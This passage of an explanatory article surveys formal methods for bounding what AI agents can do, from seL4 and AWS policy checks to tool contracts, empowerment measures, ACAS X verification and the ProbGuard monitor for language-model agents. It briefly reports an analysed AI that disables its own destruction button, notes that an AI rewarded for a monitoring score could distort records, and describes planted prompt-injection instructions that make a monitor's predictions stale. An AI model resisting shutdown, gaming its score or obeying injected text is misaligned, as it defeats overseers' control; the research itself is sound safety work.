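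The proof took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone had already shown, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, that an abstract description of seL4's access control fits the take-grant model. Sewell and colleagues twice tried to connect take-grant to the detailed kernel and failed, because one seL4 call corresponds to several take-grant steps and the conditions for a step may not hold partway through the call. They avoided this problem by comparing the kernel with a fixed policy. An earlier proof that the kernel's C code matches its specification extended the results to the code.

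According to the seL4 project's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found an integrity defect in seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the integrity proofs were finished. People have found defects in unverified versions of the kernel and in parts that the proofs assume are correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) lists those parts as the hardware, some hand-written assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code.

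The seL4 kernel controls memory and messages, but it can't distinguish a backup from other data. If an agent is allowed to send messages to a cloud provider, seL4 can guarantee which component sent a message, but the message's effects depend on the provider's permissions.

### Checking permissions in the cloud

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, write policies that determine who may do what to their data and machines. AWS checks these policies automatically. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates the policies into logical formulas. A program called an SMT solver then looks for a request that a policy would allow but the customer wants to forbid. If no such request exists, the policy blocks everything the customer wants to forbid.

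The underlying problem is PSPACE-complete, like the one for the access matrix without creation, but that is a worst-case result, and solvers can handle the policies people write in practice. Whalen reports in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* that AWS uses such solvers more than a billion times a day, which includes checks on code and hardware as well as on policies and networks.

AWS also analyses which machines can communicate. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (2019) describes a tool that handles networks with hundreds of thousands of machines, routers and firewall rules. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, by Bayless, Backes and colleagues, describes another that determines whether one point in a network can reach another. If it can't, the tool identifies which settings block the path, so a developer can see what keeps an agent isolated.

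Customers still have to specify what they want to forbid. Even "public access" needs a definition. Zelkova counts a policy as public if, among other conditions, it admits more than a certain number of internet addresses (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*). Several kinds of policy can also apply to the same request, so checking each one alone can give the wrong answer. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues built a tool that models how the policies interact.

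In Miller's terms, a policy check covers current permissions, which aren't safe to rely on alone. A developer who wants to limit an agent must also show that it can't change the policies and that no service it can contact will act on its behalf. A network check shows which services the agent can contact, but not what they will do with its messages. AWS has one advantage over a customer who learns the rules from a dashboard, as in the PocketOS case, because it both writes the model and runs the service.

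### Contracts for an agent's tools

Permissions are usually all or nothing. An agent either may delete the data or may not, though deleting it is harmless while a backup exists. *Contracts* make the permission depend on the circumstances. In *ToolGate* (2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues attach one to each tool that a language-model agent can use, written as:

{P} t {Q}

P is the precondition, which must hold before the agent can use tool t, and Q is the postcondition, which the result must satisfy. The notation comes from Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for proving programs correct. The system keeps a record of what it has established so far, with a name, a value and a type for each fact. At each step:

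1. The language model describes what it needs, and the system finds the most relevant tools.
2. The system discards every tool whose precondition doesn't hold according to the record.
3. It picks one of the remaining tools, favouring the most relevant, and runs it.
4. If the result satisfies the postcondition, the system updates the record. Otherwise it throws the result away and leaves the record as it was.

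On the file server, two preconditions are enough to prevent the loss of all the data. The agent can delete the live data only if a backup exists, and can delete the backup only if the live data exists. It keeps all five of its original actions and can reach six states, none of them harmful. That is two more states than it could reach if the developer had removed its right to delete backups. To prove that no harmful state is reachable, the developer only has to check that each of the five tools, used when its precondition holds, leaves at least one copy in place. If each tool does, so does every sequence of tools, so the developer doesn't have to search through sequences. The check would also reveal the maintenance program's effect, because an accurate contract for sending the notice would have to state that the backup may disappear.

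Liu and colleagues tested whether contracts help agents finish tasks, not whether they prevent harm. Agents running GPT-5.2 completed 45% of tasks that involved managing code repositories when they used ToolGate, compared with 39% with the next-best method and 24% with a simple method that alternates between reasoning and using tools. This suggests that contracts needn't make agents less useful, but the contracts in this experiment mainly kept invalid results out of the agents' reasoning.

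The precondition matters much more for safety than the postcondition, because the system checks the postcondition after the tool has run, and rejecting the result of a deletion doesn't restore the file. But the precondition check is reliable only if the record is accurate. If an administrator deletes the backup and nothing updates the record, the precondition for deleting the data still appears to hold, and the agent can destroy the last copy.

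## Which reachable futures should count

A developer who proves that an agent can't reach a harmful state can ignore all the harmless ones. Relative reachability measures the average loss in how reachable all states are, and empowerment measures how much information actions can carry into future states. Both include every state in the model, so their results depend on what the modeller chose to record.

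### One server, four descriptions

Suppose the file agent could always change ten display settings, such as dark mode, and the modeller now adds them to the three facts that describe the server. The server then has 2¹⁰ × 8 = 8,192 states, and the agent can reach all of them within 13 steps. The agent's empowerment rises from 3 bits to 13, although its abilities have not changed.

Relative reachability passes this test because it is an average, and the agent can change the settings back at any time. It fails the test when the extra detail concerns something irreversible. Suppose the modeller records which of 15 texts the notice contained. The notice now has 16 possible conditions, counting "unsent", so the server has 4 × 16 = 64 states. Sending one text makes the other 14 and "unsent" unreachable, so 4 of the 64 states remain reachable.

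A modeller might instead record whether the live data is the original or a restored copy. The data is then original, restored or gone, which gives 12 states. The table shows the undiscounted penalty for each action under the four descriptions.

| Description | States | Delete data while a backup exists | Delete backup | Send notice | Delete the last copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three facts | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
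| With ten display settings | 8,192 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| With the text of the notice | 64 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| With a mark on restored data | 12 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

With the mark, a deletion that the agent can repair in one step carries twice the penalty of a permanent loss of the data. An auditor might care about the difference between an original and a restored copy, but most customers wouldn't, and the mathematics doesn't determine which view is right.

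Including the text of the notice in the state also reduces the penalty for later harm. Once the agent has sent a notice, destroying both copies adds 3/8 to the total penalty under the three-fact description, but only 3/64, or about 0.05, when the state includes the text.

A count also doesn't show *which* states are reachable. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and put a vase there to be destroyed without changing empowerment, because it has swapped some options for others. On the server, an agent that loses the backup but gains one display setting still has eight reachable states. Relative reachability detects such swaps because it compares states one by one, so gains don't cancel losses.

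### Counting goals instead of states

One alternative is to count the goals that a person could achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of this kind for AI systems whose purpose is to increase people's power. A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's capability, C(s, g), is how well they would do from state s if they pursued g:

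C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g

C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state outside g

C(s, g) = γ · (average of C(s′, g) over the next states s′) otherwise

This is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. The average uses the AI's own policy and a model of how people with that goal behave, including their mistakes.

Heitzig and Potham start from conditions that any measure of a person's capability to reach a goal should meet. It should depend only on how probable each course of events is. It should be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and 1 only once they have reached it. Before then, it should depend only on their capability in the possible next states and rise continuously with it. If two situations share a possible next state, that state shouldn't affect which situation ranks higher. Many formulas meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham choose the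 simplest.

They then combine the capabilities into a single number, individual power, which has to meet seven conditions:

- The names of the goals make no difference.
- Power rises continuously with each capability.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which state ranks higher.
- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
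- Delaying every goal equally doesn't change the ranking of states.
- If a person faces two situations that don't interact, their power in the two adds up.

Apart from the choice of unit, only one family of formulas meets all seven:

W(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ > 1

The sum runs over all the goals a person might have. Someone who can be certain of achieving any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ comes from the preference for reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With ζ = 2, a choice between two coin tosses, which puts four goals within reach at even odds, is worth log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

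Because the formula accounts for people's mistakes, more options can mean less power. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as each of the others. A menu of 19 options then gives them about 2.4 bits, the most for a menu of any length, while a menu of 100 gives them 1.5. Empowerment would favour the longer menu, because that menu has more distinguishable results and empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

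Some experimental evidence suggests that the idea works in a small grid world. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a robot on an earlier version of the measure. A locked door stood between a person and part of the grid, and the robot treated every open square as a place the person might want to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without any information about where the person was going.

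The list of goals brings back the problem of description, though. Suppose the list for a customer of the file server contains "my data survives" and one goal for each of 15 wordings of the notice. A service that loses the data but will send any wording on request gives the customer log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits. A service that keeps the data but never sends a notice gives them log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others. They suggest avoiding this problem by making each state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But in their 2025 paper they had warned that single-state goals behave badly when someone refines the world model, as the modeller did by recording the text of the notice. A designer who makes each state a goal therefore still has to choose the states carefully.

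### A chain from goals to empowerment

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use a third quantity, *goal revelation*, to examine how far a measure of information can stand in for the ability to achieve goals. A person has one of N equally likely goals, and an observer watches what happens without knowing which goal it is. Goal revelation is the information, in bits, that the observer gains about the goal. It can't exceed log₂ N, and it is zero if the person behaves the same way whatever their goal.

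Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions ≤ empowerment

The "information from actions" is what the person's actual behaviour carries into the world. Their version of empowerment lets the person react to events and covers the whole history of states rather than just the last one. The proof takes three steps:

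1. The observer guesses the goal by checking which goal the history satisfied. This requires that no history satisfies two goals. The guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, so frequent success leaves the observer with little uncertainty. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the success rate into a lower bound on goal revelation.
2. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the history can't reveal more about the goal than the actions carry into it.
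3. The person's actual behaviour is one of those that empowerment considers when it takes the maximum.

If c is the average of C(s, g)^ζ over the N goals, the lower bound is:

floor = log₂ N − h(1 − c) − (1 − c) · log₂(N − 1)

Here h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). The floor is zero if c is below 1/N, the success rate of blind guessing. It rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when the person can achieve every goal with certainty.

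Goal revelation can be less than log₂ N because different goals may lead a person to behave in the same way, or because different behaviour may produce histories that look alike. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most one bit about the person's goal, however skilfully the person acts.

### Useless switches and swapped buttons

The chain implies that people who can achieve their goals have some empowerment, but people with a lot of empowerment may still be unable to achieve any of their goals.

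Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with a construction that works like the display settings. A person in a hall wants to be in one of the four rooms leading off it. The hall also has seven switches that do nothing except change position. An AI assistant can either make the switches work and block the doors, or open the doors and freeze the switches. The table gives the results over three steps.

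| Assistant's choice | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the right room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switches work, doors blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Doors open, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each step, so three steps give 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the doors open, they can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hall, which makes 13 histories. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore block the doors. Counting only final states doesn't help, since the board can end up in 64 positions (6 bits) and the person in only 5 places (2.32 bits). The gap has no upper limit, because the hall's designer can always add switches.

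Goal revelation avoids this error but allows another. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a button for each. Either button works 90% of the time and otherwise leads to the same failure. An observer who sees the outcome gains 0.9 bits about the goal, above the floor of 0.53 bits. If the buttons' wiring is swapped, the person never gets what they want. The observer still gains 0.9 bits, because the outcome identifies the button, and therefore the goal, as often as before. The person's empowerment doesn't change either. Only capability, which depends on whether each outcome matches the goal behind it, falls to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that a measure can't guarantee success if it stays the same when goals are paired with different outcomes.

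The swap matters less if the person can learn, since anyone who notices it can press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. The theorem assumes they carry on as before. This is realistic when people act only once, or when they can't see the result until it is too late to respond.

These are artificial cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested 50,000 random ones, in 1,000 sets of 50. In each case, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, with random probabilities linking them. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and they always took the action most likely to achieve it. The inequalities held every time. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

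Within each set, the researchers compared how the measures ranked the 50 cases. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.75 between empowerment and goal revelation, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. The top-ranked case was the same for empowerment and goal revelation 57.8% of the time, and for goal revelation and the floor 41.8% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, because two random choices from 50 cases would match only 2% of the time. Even when the top cases differed, they were usually close in rank, and the case with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment across all sets.

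The agreement weakened as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. The test also had no useless outcomes and no swapped controls, so it left out both problems described above. A real computer has many details that nobody cares about, so the hall with the switches is probably the better guide to how empowerment would perform on one.

### What each repair asks of the designer

Krakovna and colleagues propose the simplest repair, which is to add a weight for each state to relative reachability, because people value access to some states far more than to others. They suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

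Obvious weights don't work well on the file server. Suppose the designer gives the two harmful states a weight of zero and the other six equal weights that add up to 1. Sending the notice at the start then gets a penalty of 0.5, still more than the 0.33 for deleting the last copy. For deletion to get the larger penalty, each harmless state in which the notice has gone out would need more than twice the weight of one in which it hasn't. A designer who thinks the notice is unimportant would have no reason to choose such weights. To arrive at them, the designer would already have to know which penalties they wanted and work backwards.

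Grouping expresses that judgement more directly. The designer declares that states differing only in the notice are the same, which leaves four groups. Sending the notice then carries no penalty, whatever its text, and deleting the last copy still carries a penalty of 0.25. But grouping can hide harm. If one of the 15 texts libels a competitor, the measure will treat it like the rest. Merging the states before working out what the agent can reach is also risky. With the maintenance program that deletes the backup on receiving a notice, for example, a model that omits the notice gets the reachable states wrong. The designer should compute the reachable states in full and group them only when counting.

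If the designer specifies which states are harmful, the number of reachable states no longer matters. The earliest the agent can lose all the data is k = 2, whether the server has 8 states or 8,192. This repair is the most stable of the four, but it covers only the harms the designer lists.

A designer who uses a family of human goals doesn't need to list harms, and useless switches get no value. But the designer has to supply the goals, decide how finely to divide them, and model how people pursue each one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their results for the modelled person apply to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. They also warn that an AI that maximises people's capability could manipulate the choice of goals.

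Those who prefer plain counting can object that all four repairs bring back the value judgement the measure was meant to avoid. If a developer could reliably say which states matter, they could put that into the reward function and wouldn't need a separate safeguard. A safeguard is most useful when the developer has misunderstood what people want, and then the weights are likely to contain the same mistake. Heitzig and Potham have some sympathy with this position and prefer to rely on the structure of the world model rather than its meaning, partly because it is hard to list the capabilities that matter most to people.

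The objection identifies a real drawback, but plain counting also requires judgement. Someone decided to record the text of the notice and not the text of the data, and that decision nearly doubled one penalty. Equal weights give the most influence to whatever the modeller described in the most detail. Modellers choose the level of detail for unrelated reasons, such as what the software logs, so the weights are arbitrary rather than neutral.

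The repairs also require much less than a full account of human values. People who disagree about politics or religion can agree that a company's last copy of its data matters more than the wording of a notice. A developer can check a judgement like that by computing the penalties under several descriptions. If adding a detail nobody cares about changes the ranking of two actions, the developer shouldn't rely on that ranking.

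### Limiting an AI's power and preserving people's

Developers can use the same formula to limit an AI's power or protect people's, depending on whose actions it measures. They might cap the AI's empowerment, or require that the AI never reduce a person's. Capability can also serve both purposes. C(s, g) over k steps equals V, the worst-case probability calculated for the file server at the start, if the "person" is the agent, the "goal" is the harmful set, γ = 1 and the agent pursues harm as effectively as possible.

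Including details that don't matter makes the count of reachable futures too high. When the count is used to cap the AI, this only causes false alarms. When it is used to preserve people's power, it can hide a disaster, because a person who can no longer open any door but can flip some new switches appears to be better off. A count that is too low is dangerous when capping the AI but only overcautious when protecting people. A developer who isn't sure which details matter should therefore include them when measuring the AI and leave them out when measuring people.

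The two aims can also conflict. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI which increases people's power might gain even more for itself, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. In their analysis of a simple case, the AI usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. They say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since the AI causes them only when they increase people's power overall. Someone who wants to limit what an AI can do would still count disabling the button as a failure.

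Helping one person can also harm another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite an experiment by Claire Yang and co-authors in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of the environments tested. Heitzig and Potham's formula for whole populations counteracts this by giving extra weight to those with the least power. At one setting of the formula, if two people each have a single choice between two options, no gain to one can make up for taking away the other's choice.

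Developers could monitor people's power in a system that is already running. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second lower bound on goal revelation that needs only two figures from a system's records and allows goals to overlap. One is p, the share of sessions in which users got what they wanted. The other is q, the average share of all the goals on the list that a session satisfied, whether or not the user was pursuing them:

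goal revelation ≥ p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose there are eight goals and q is 0.15. If users succeed 90% of the time, the bound is 2.02 bits out of a possible 3, and if they succeed half the time, it is 0.49. If they never succeed, the bound is still 0.23, because consistent failure also gives information about the goal. A developer therefore has to check that the success rate, p, is above q before treating a higher bound as good news. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against rewarding an AI for its score, since that would give it a reason to distort the records.

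## Everything the agent could do, or what its policy will do

Once a developer has decided which futures count, they still have to decide whether to compute them from every action the agent could take or only from those its policy will take. A bound based on R(k), which follows every available action, requires no trust in the agent. The drawback is that an agent with useful tools can nearly always do harm with them.

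Suppose the law requires the company to erase a former customer's data on request, including the backup, and the company gives this job to the file agent. The agent must be able to delete both copies, so it can also erase, in two steps, the data of a customer who never asked. The same is true of any agent with the permissions for the job. The bound is correct, but the company can satisfy it only by not giving the job to an agent.

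The alternative is to follow only the actions that the agent's actual policy, π, might choose:

R_π(0) = {s₀}

R_π(i + 1) = R_π(i), plus every state that an action π might choose can produce, with probability above zero, from some state in R_π(i)

This set is never larger than R(k) and can be much smaller. But computing it requires working out what π would do in every state the agent might reach, and starting again whenever π changes.

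If the developer doesn't discard unlikely words, an agent built on a language model might take any action it could take, because the model gives every possible next word some probability. The states it might reach under its own policy are then the same as those it could reach under any policy, and only their probabilities differ. Suppose that at each step, when nobody has asked for an erasure, the agent deletes the live data by mistake with probability 0.02, deletes the backup with probability 0.01, and otherwise does nothing. If deletions always work, it loses both copies within two steps with probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500. The maximum probability over all policies is 1. A company might accept a risk of one in 2,500, but it would need good reason to think that these error rates are accurate and will stay accurate.

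### A network and an aircraft, analysed together

Researchers have worked on this problem for years in aircraft collision avoidance. A bound over all policies is useless there, because any aircraft can steer into another. ACAS X is a family of systems that advise pilots or drones on how to avoid nearby aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, computed the best advice for every state and stored the results in a table. The table was too large for the computers on board, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. The networks make some mistakes, and no finite number of simulated flights can show where all of them are.

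Early work checked single decisions, such as whether a network always orders a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and closing. A network can pass every such check and still steer two aircraft together over the following minute. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore analysed the network and the aircraft's motion together. They built two notional systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS tells the aircraft to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS tells it to turn. Both give new advice every second. The analysis goes like this:

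1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells, each covering a range of positions and speeds or headings.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find every piece of advice the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. Start with all the cells in which an encounter can begin.
4. For each of these cells, and each piece of advice possible there, compute a region that certainly contains every situation that could follow one second later. The cells that this region touches are the next reachable set.
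5. Repeat until the set includes a near collision or stops changing.

A near collision means the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The network's policy is fixed, but each piece of advice allows the pilot a range of accelerations or turn rates. The analysis covers all of them, just as the analysis of the shared file server covered everything the administrator might do.

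| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network agrees with the table | 94.9% of the time | 97.9% of the time |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Queries to the verification tool | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for the queries | 5.54 hours | 227 hours |
| Result under the strictest assumptions about motion | Safe, with 390 feet of vertical separation when the aircraft meet | Safe, with 1,046 feet of horizontal separation |

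In both cases the reachable set stopped changing, so the proofs hold for any length of time, but they depend heavily on the assumptions. The VerticalCAS analysis assumed an intruder in level flight. It still gave a proof when the pilot's acceleration could differ from the expected value by 5 feet per second squared, which left a separation of 101 feet, but it failed at 6. The HorizontalCAS analysis fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. It failed when the speeds were equal, when position measurements could be off by 5%, and when turn rates could vary even slightly. Retraining the networks to give warnings more readily fixed the turn-rate failure.

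Some of the failures pointed to real faults. If the pilot could take three seconds to respond, VerticalCAS kept reversing its advice between climbing and descending. Adding a rule against repeated reversals made the proof succeed again. Other failures may have been false alarms, because the cells and regions cover more than can actually happen.

### Backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the safety of 45 networks made for an early prototype of the drone version. They covered the full range of speeds, up to 1,200 feet per second. They also made assumptions that favoured the system, namely that its sensors were perfect, the drone followed all advice exactly and at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

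They avoided analysing the inside of the networks by rounding the state before a network receives it, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so they could simply run the network on each one they needed. They then worked backwards from the near collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups:

4 positions × 11 drone speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous pieces of advice × 2 cases for vertical motion

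For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft would have been one second earlier, kept only the situations in which a network would have given the advice that led to the collision, and repeated the process. If no earlier situations remain, that group is safe. If the process reaches situations in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin, an encounter can end in a collision.

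The search usually found such a route in under a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow drone turned as soon as a fast intruder came into range but couldn't get out of the way in time, which a longer range might fix. In another, the intruder was catching up from behind, and the drone was already moving out of its path when the system turned it back, causing a collision that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Those angles represent the same direction but are very different inputs to a network.

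They did prove that there were no collisions for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof covers the networks with rounding, not the original ones. When they extended the range to slower drones, they soon found collisions again, including one on the original networks at 964 feet per second.

The two studies are consistent. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, as in HorizontalCAS, their method took 60.6 seconds to prove the rounded system safe. Many of the collisions they found involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, a combination that the 2019 proof left out. A proof about an actual policy can be correct and still cover few of the conditions in which people will use the policy.

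Random testing found far fewer of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights, and only about seven ended in a near collision. The drone was flying at 343 feet per second or slower in all of those, so someone relying on the simulations could easily have concluded that faster drones were safe.

### How informative were the probabilities?

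A reachability proof fails if any sequence of accelerations leads to a collision, however unlikely. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead gave each acceleration a probability and bounded the chance of a near collision. They used networks based on VerticalCAS and a deliberately clumsy pilot, who responds one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. For a cell c that isn't already a near collision:

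Pr(c) = max over advice possible in c of Σ pᵢ · (the highest Pr among the cells that outcome i could lead to)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, meaning one combination of the two aircraft's accelerations. The formula overstates the risk in two ways. It assumes the worst advice that the network gives anywhere in the cell, and it assumes that every outcome leads to the worst cell within reach. Splitting the important cells reduces both errors. In a simplified version with the intruder descending at a fixed speed, the bound changed as follows:

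| Cells | Computing time | Bound on the chance of a near collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 340,000 | 157 seconds | 1.0 |
| 690,000 | 218 seconds | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 565 seconds | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 seconds | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 6,336 seconds | 0.0268 |

The first two bounds are correct but useless, because no probability can be above 1. For the full model, the analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores. Starting 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, it bounded the probability of a near collision at 0.0473 for aircraft in level flight and 0.0605 for the worst starting position. A 6% chance of a near collision is far too high for an airline. But in level flight the bound was close to the rate in simulations, so most of the remaining risk probably comes from the clumsy pilot rather than from the method. The analysis also revealed a mistake in how the researchers had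 generated the network's policy.

### Envelopes and exceptions

Later work has partly moved away from following a particular network through time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, begin with a *control envelope*, a rule that says which actions are acceptable in each state. For a car following another at a constant speed, the envelope always allows full braking, and allows coasting or accelerating only if the gap and the speeds meet certain conditions. The method has two parts:

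1. Prove that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for ever. This part involves the car's motion but no neural network.
2. Prove that the network stays within the envelope in every state that such a controller could reach. This part involves the network but no prediction of where the car goes next.

The first part is a bound that holds for every policy that obeys a rule, much like the bound that tool contracts gave for the file server. The second part requires analysing the policy, but only one decision at a time. For vertical collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed all the regions containing counterexamples in others. If the network changes, only the second part needs repeating.

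In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) take a different approach for the open-source versions of both systems, comparing the network with the original table at every point on its grid and storing the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. The aircraft checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it. Their networks got at least 97% of the entries right, and the combined system took up almost a thousandth of the table's space for horizontal advice and less than a tenth for vertical advice. This guarantees the same advice as the table at the grid points, but it doesn't cover situations between them or prove that following the table prevents collisions.

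Researchers also still use the ACAS Xu networks to test tools that don't model motion. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that a network gives one particular kind of wrong advice in a single decision, rather than over a flight.

### Estimating what a language-model agent will do

The collision-avoidance networks have only a few numerical inputs, each with a known range. A language-model agent reads text of almost any kind, so nobody can divide its inputs into cells and check each one. If the environment has few enough states, researchers can query the model in every state, as the study that used Storm did. Otherwise, they usually have to observe the agent's behavior and extrapolate.

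Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, do this with a monitor that predicts trouble before it happens. The 2026 version of their paper gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor works like this:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates. Here they are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.
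2. The developer runs the agent many times and counts how often it moves from each abstract state to each other one. The counts give a Markov chain.
3. While the agent is working, the monitor looks up its present abstract state and calculates the probability that it will stay safe from there on.
4. If the probability is below a threshold, θ, the monitor intervenes. It can stop the agent, or add a warning to the prompt that names the rule at risk and gives the evidence.

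For the household agents, the probability of moving from state i to state j is:

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

In this formula, nᵢⱼ is the number of times the agent has moved from i to j, nᵢ is its total number of moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of moves from i that the expert considers possible. Adding 1 gives a possible move a nonzero probability even if it hasn't happened yet. If the agent has made 97 moves from a state with three possible successors and has never moved to one of them, that successor gets a probability of 1/100.

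The researchers tested the monitor on household tasks in a simulator, with an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

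Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent then completed fewer than a fifth as many tasks as before. Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent still completed 80.4% as many tasks as before. (The survey by Dantas and colleagues mistakenly gives 80.4% as the completion rate, which was 47.74%.) Warnings seem to be the better trade-off, though one run in seven was still unsafe.

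The best-known figures for the monitor are its warning times, which come from Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms in a set of safe drives, and in the best of seven scenarios it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning before a collision or a breach of traffic law. In three scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one of those it came only 0.01 seconds ahead, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check takes. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but at that setting the monitor also raised the alarm on every safe drive, so its alarms didn't distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones.

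### Why this is an estimate and not a bound

Katz and colleagues took the worst advice in each cell, so their figure can be too high but not too low. ProbGuard's Markov chain records what the agent usually did in the sampled runs instead of the worst case, so the calculated risk can be too low as easily as too high.

More runs would help with part of this. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per task for the household agents, but report that it would take between 530 and about 100,000 to get within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence. Even with that many runs, an estimated 0.9 chance of staying safe could really be 0.8. The statistical guarantee also assumes that the abstract state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the robot behaves differently after an interruption, and no predicate records interruptions, more runs won't correct the error.

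A more serious problem is that the method assumes the agent will keep behaving as it did in the samples. The researchers collect the runs before deployment and don't update the chain afterwards. The agent's policy can change if the developer switches to a newer model or rewrites the prompt, or if the agent reads a web page containing instructions planted by an attacker. The monitor's predictions would still be based on the old policy. The survey lists adversarial cases among those ProbGuard doesn't address.

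The file server shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attacker takes control of the agent in a fraction q of two-step runs and always uses it to destroy both copies. The chance of losing everything is then:

(1 − q) · 0.0004 + q · 1

With q = 0.01, this is about 0.0104, 26 times the estimate from normal runs. Nearly all of it comes from the attacker, so the risk depends mostly on what the agent could do under the worst policy. A developer who expects attacks therefore gains little from measuring the agent's ordinary mistakes more precisely.

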